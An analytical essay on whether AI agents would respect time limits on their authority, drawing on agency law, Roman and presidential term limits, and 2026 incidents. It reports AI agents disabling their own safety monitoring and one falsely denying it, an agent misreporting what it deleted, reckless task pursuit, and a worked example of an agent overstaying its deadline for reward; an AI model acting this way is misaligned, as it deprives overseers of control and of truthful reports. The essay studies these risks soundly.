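*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) argues that agency law does not fit AI agents. A human agent has a principal who controls him, while an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user. An AI agent also has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it. If it causes harm, the victim may struggle to show which company was at fault.

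*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper on Cheong's website, makes largely the same case, so it adds little independent support. It gives the useful example of LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose AI agents pitch new authors' books to publishers. An AI agent can't owe an author legal duties or pay her compensation, so she would have to hold LitAI responsible.

This objection matters less for time limits than for other duties. If the author hired LitAI for a year and its software was still pitching her book in the thirteenth month, she could complain to LitAI. Desai and Riedl also want companies to remain responsible. They criticize Air Canada for arguing, unsuccessfully, that its customer-service chatbot was "a separate legal entity."

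Much of the political record does not depend on lawsuits either. Courts rarely made presidents leave office, and the tribunes, rather than a court, forced Lucius Manlius to resign as dictator in 363 BC.

A more serious problem is that the people instructing an AI agent may disagree about when its authority ends. According to Desai and Riedl, rules that OpenAI published in February 2025 told its models to put the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. If a user told a shopping agent to stop on Friday, but the developer had told it never to abandon an order, that ranking would favor the developer.

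Giving the user complete control would create a different danger. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent loyal only to its user might ignore its developer's safety rules. When authority is time-limited, one remedy would be to let any of these parties end it early but only the user extend it.

### Lessons about the grantor

Some lessons from human office-holders concern only the people who grant authority, so those lessons would apply even to an AI agent that always stopped when told.

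Renewal is likely to become routine because reviewing takes much longer than approving. If a manager has to renew an AI agent's authority every working day, a proper ten-minute review each time would take about 42 hours over 250 days, while spending five seconds clicking "approve" would take about 21 minutes. With twenty agents, the reviews would take more than 800 hours a year, and few managers would do them. A one-hour review every three months would take four hours a year for each agent, and the manager might actually do it.

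Reviewers also depend on the holder's account of its work, as Congress did with the phone-records program. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent said it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in its current session. A user who relied on its report would have made the wrong decision, even though the agent was not deliberately deceiving anyone. An AI agent's explanation of its reasoning can also leave out what led to its choice.

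The reporting requirements that Desai and Riedl favor would help most if the AI agent could not edit the record. A bank statement or a shop's order history is better evidence for a renewal decision than the agent's own summary.

Outsiders may honor authority that has expired, as a house buyer might by accepting a lapsed power of attorney. A shop that receives an access token can check when it expires. But some AI agents click and type in a web browser as a person would. If the sister's AI agent is logged in to her account, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from her and have no expiry time to check. Some shops object to agents using their sites this way. Desai and Riedl note that in March 2026 a court issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, an AI company, over shopping software that used Amazon's site without identifying itself.

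It is uncertain whether the sister would have to pay for something the AI agent bought after its term ended. As Kolt notes, the Restatement counts only people, organizations and other bodies with legal capacity as agents, so the rules on apparent authority may not apply directly. A court could still treat the purchase as hers because it came from her account.

### Why an AI agent might keep going

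Rome's decemvirs said they had to stay in office because they had not finished the laws. This was probably an excuse, but an AI agent could actually keep going because its task is unfinished. If its training rewards finished work, a deadline is an obstacle. Desai and Riedl describe a chess program whose only goal is to win. If it could act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent or take extra computing power to help it win.

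Suppose an AI agent's training has in effect given it 10 points for booking a flight and a penalty of 3 points for working past its deadline. When the deadline arrives at 17:00, the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing the booking if it continues. Continuing is worth 5 points on average (80 percent of 10, minus 3), and stopping is worth nothing. The agent would stop only if the penalty were at least 8 points. Real models do not necessarily keep such a score, but the example shows how a strong preference for results can outweigh a weak preference for stopping on time.

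Kolt discusses one possible remedy: training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want. Suppose that booking late gains 10 points if the sister still wants the flight and loses 20 if she doesn't. If the AI agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she wants it, booking is worth 6 − 8, or −2 points on average. The agent therefore asks first, which is worth 6 points minus something for the interruption, because it will book only if she says yes.

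But if the AI agent is 95 percent sure, booking without asking is worth 9.5 − 1, or 8.5 points. Asking is worth 9.5 points minus the interruption. If the interruption counts for 2 points, asking is worth 7.5, so the agent will book without asking. The method therefore works badly when an AI agent is confident and wrong.

There are also reasons to expect an AI agent to stop when its authority expires. Unlike a president, who might benefit from holding authority for its own sake, the agent gains nothing from it. Developers can train it to treat the deadline as part of the job, so that booking a flight at 17:05 counts as a failure if its authority ended at 17:00. It can leave notes for whoever takes over.

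An AI agent might instead exceed its time limit by mistake. Kolt thinks AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas the usual problem with human agents is motivation. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that models follow instructions less reliably when they are given many instructions or the conversation is long. An AI agent could therefore lose track of a deadline that the user mentioned hours earlier.

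AI agents have trouble planning for budgets. Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a model could process up to 30 times as much text in one run of a coding task as in another. Models also underestimated how much text they would process. If one run cost $2, another could cost $60, so an agent with a $20 budget might start a job it could normally afford and run out of money partway through.

Shapira and colleagues also describe an AI agent that started background processes with no set end. When someone asked about such processes in general, it correctly identified the risk, but it did nothing about the ones it had started. Nobody had given those processes a deadline, so the case does not show that the AI agent would have ignored one. A direct test would give AI agents clear deadlines and budgets that run out before the work is finished, then count how many agents stop.

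### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent exceeds its scope when it does something it was never allowed to do, and outlasts its term when it does something permitted after its authority has expired. If an agent is allowed to spend $500 by 17:00, spending $600 at 16:00 exceeds its scope, and spending $300 at 17:30 outlasts its term. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded their scope.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told its user it had not removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

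In the other case, someone had told the AI agent not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. The agent treated this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. Applying one task's instruction to another is the closest either case comes to outlasting a term. It also resembles how Nicaragua's judges used a general constitutional right to remove a specific limit on the president.

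The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. A more clearly worded time limit might be enough to make an overeager agent stop, but an agent that tended to evade monitoring might also work around the limit, so someone else would have to enforce it.

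Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly in four cybersecurity tests, but found no attempt at concealment. That fits the idea that an AI agent can break limits because it is too intent on its task, without wanting power. But none of these cases shows how AI agents behave when their authority expires.

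### Where software differs

A president who refuses to leave office may have an army, but an AI agent runs on computers that people control, so someone can usually withdraw its credentials or switch it off. These measures can fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. Kolt adds that stopping an AI agent may be too disruptive if important work depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist being stopped.

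The people who can switch off an AI agent may prefer to keep it running. A company that charges for each task earns more if the work continues. Unlike the agent, the company has money and a reputation to lose, so fines and lawsuits can influence it. It can also lobby for renewal, as companies with temporary tax breaks do. The lessons about ambitious office-holders may therefore fit AI companies better than AI agents.

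Some presidents stay in office because they fear prosecution, a reason an AI agent doesn't have. But a fine can't deter an agent from staying, and a prize or a safe retirement can't persuade it to leave. The earlier model of whether a holder stays includes what the holder loses by failing and what it gains by leaving, and neither has an obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

Kolt argues that building AI agents to value money or freedom, so that penalties would work on them, could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. These motives would make AI agents more like the rulers who have broken term limits.

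Software can also do much more in a given time than a person can. An official who signs 20 orders a day signs about 5,000 in a working year. An AI agent that placed two orders a second would reach that number in 42 minutes. Machiavelli considered a year a long time for anyone to hold unrestricted authority, and an hour may be a long time for an AI agent. An agent's grant of authority should therefore limit the number of actions as well as the time.

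Presidents who tried to rule through a successor often failed because they could not get their choice elected. An AI agent can be copied or pass its work to others without an election. A copy with the same instructions and notes could carry on, so ending one agent's authority may achieve little. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares AI agents that nobody knows how to turn off to space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten."

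The ability to copy an AI agent also makes deadlines easier for the grantor to enforce. Hamilton worried that term limits would force out experienced leaders when a country needed them. A user who stops an agent on Friday can start an identical one on Monday under a new grant, so she gives up much less by enforcing the limit.

### Could people hand over decisions temporarily?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued over whether people should ever let AI make some of society's decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters cite self-driving cars as an example, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

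The Axios report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes," and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea," which is close to Amodei's stated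 position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei also accused rivals of relying on slogans, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

Amodei's distinction matters for time limits because a task can end by itself. A car's authority to drive can end when the passenger arrives, but governing is never finished, so an AI that governed would need a fixed end date. The distinction is less clear when tasks repeat. If a car makes every trip for ten years, its owner has in effect handed over driving, even though the car's authority ended after each trip.

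A handover can be temporary if people can still do the work when it ends. Suppose a hospital lets an AI choose drug doses for two years, and serious errors fall from 15 a year to 10. Going back to human pharmacists on schedule would mean five more errors a year, so the hospital has a good reason to renew. But if many pharmacists have left by then and the rest are out of practice, going back might raise errors to 25 a year, 15 more than with the AI. Dependence on the AI would then leave the hospital about as little real choice over renewal as Augustus's army left the Senate.

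The hospital could protect its ability to refuse by letting pharmacists choose the doses one day a week. If that kept the pharmacists as skilled as before, there would be about 0.7 more errors a year, a seventh of the difference between 15 and 10. Many hospitals might accept that, but they would have to keep paying the pharmacists and explain the extra errors to patients.

A temporary grant of authority over a whole society would be much harder to end. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Legislators in that position would depend on the AI's account when deciding whether to renew the grant. If the AI also ran the courts and the police, nobody independent of it could enforce a refusal. Democratic control of the kind Amodei describes would therefore require people to keep control of some of those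 institutions, and the skills to run them, throughout the grant.
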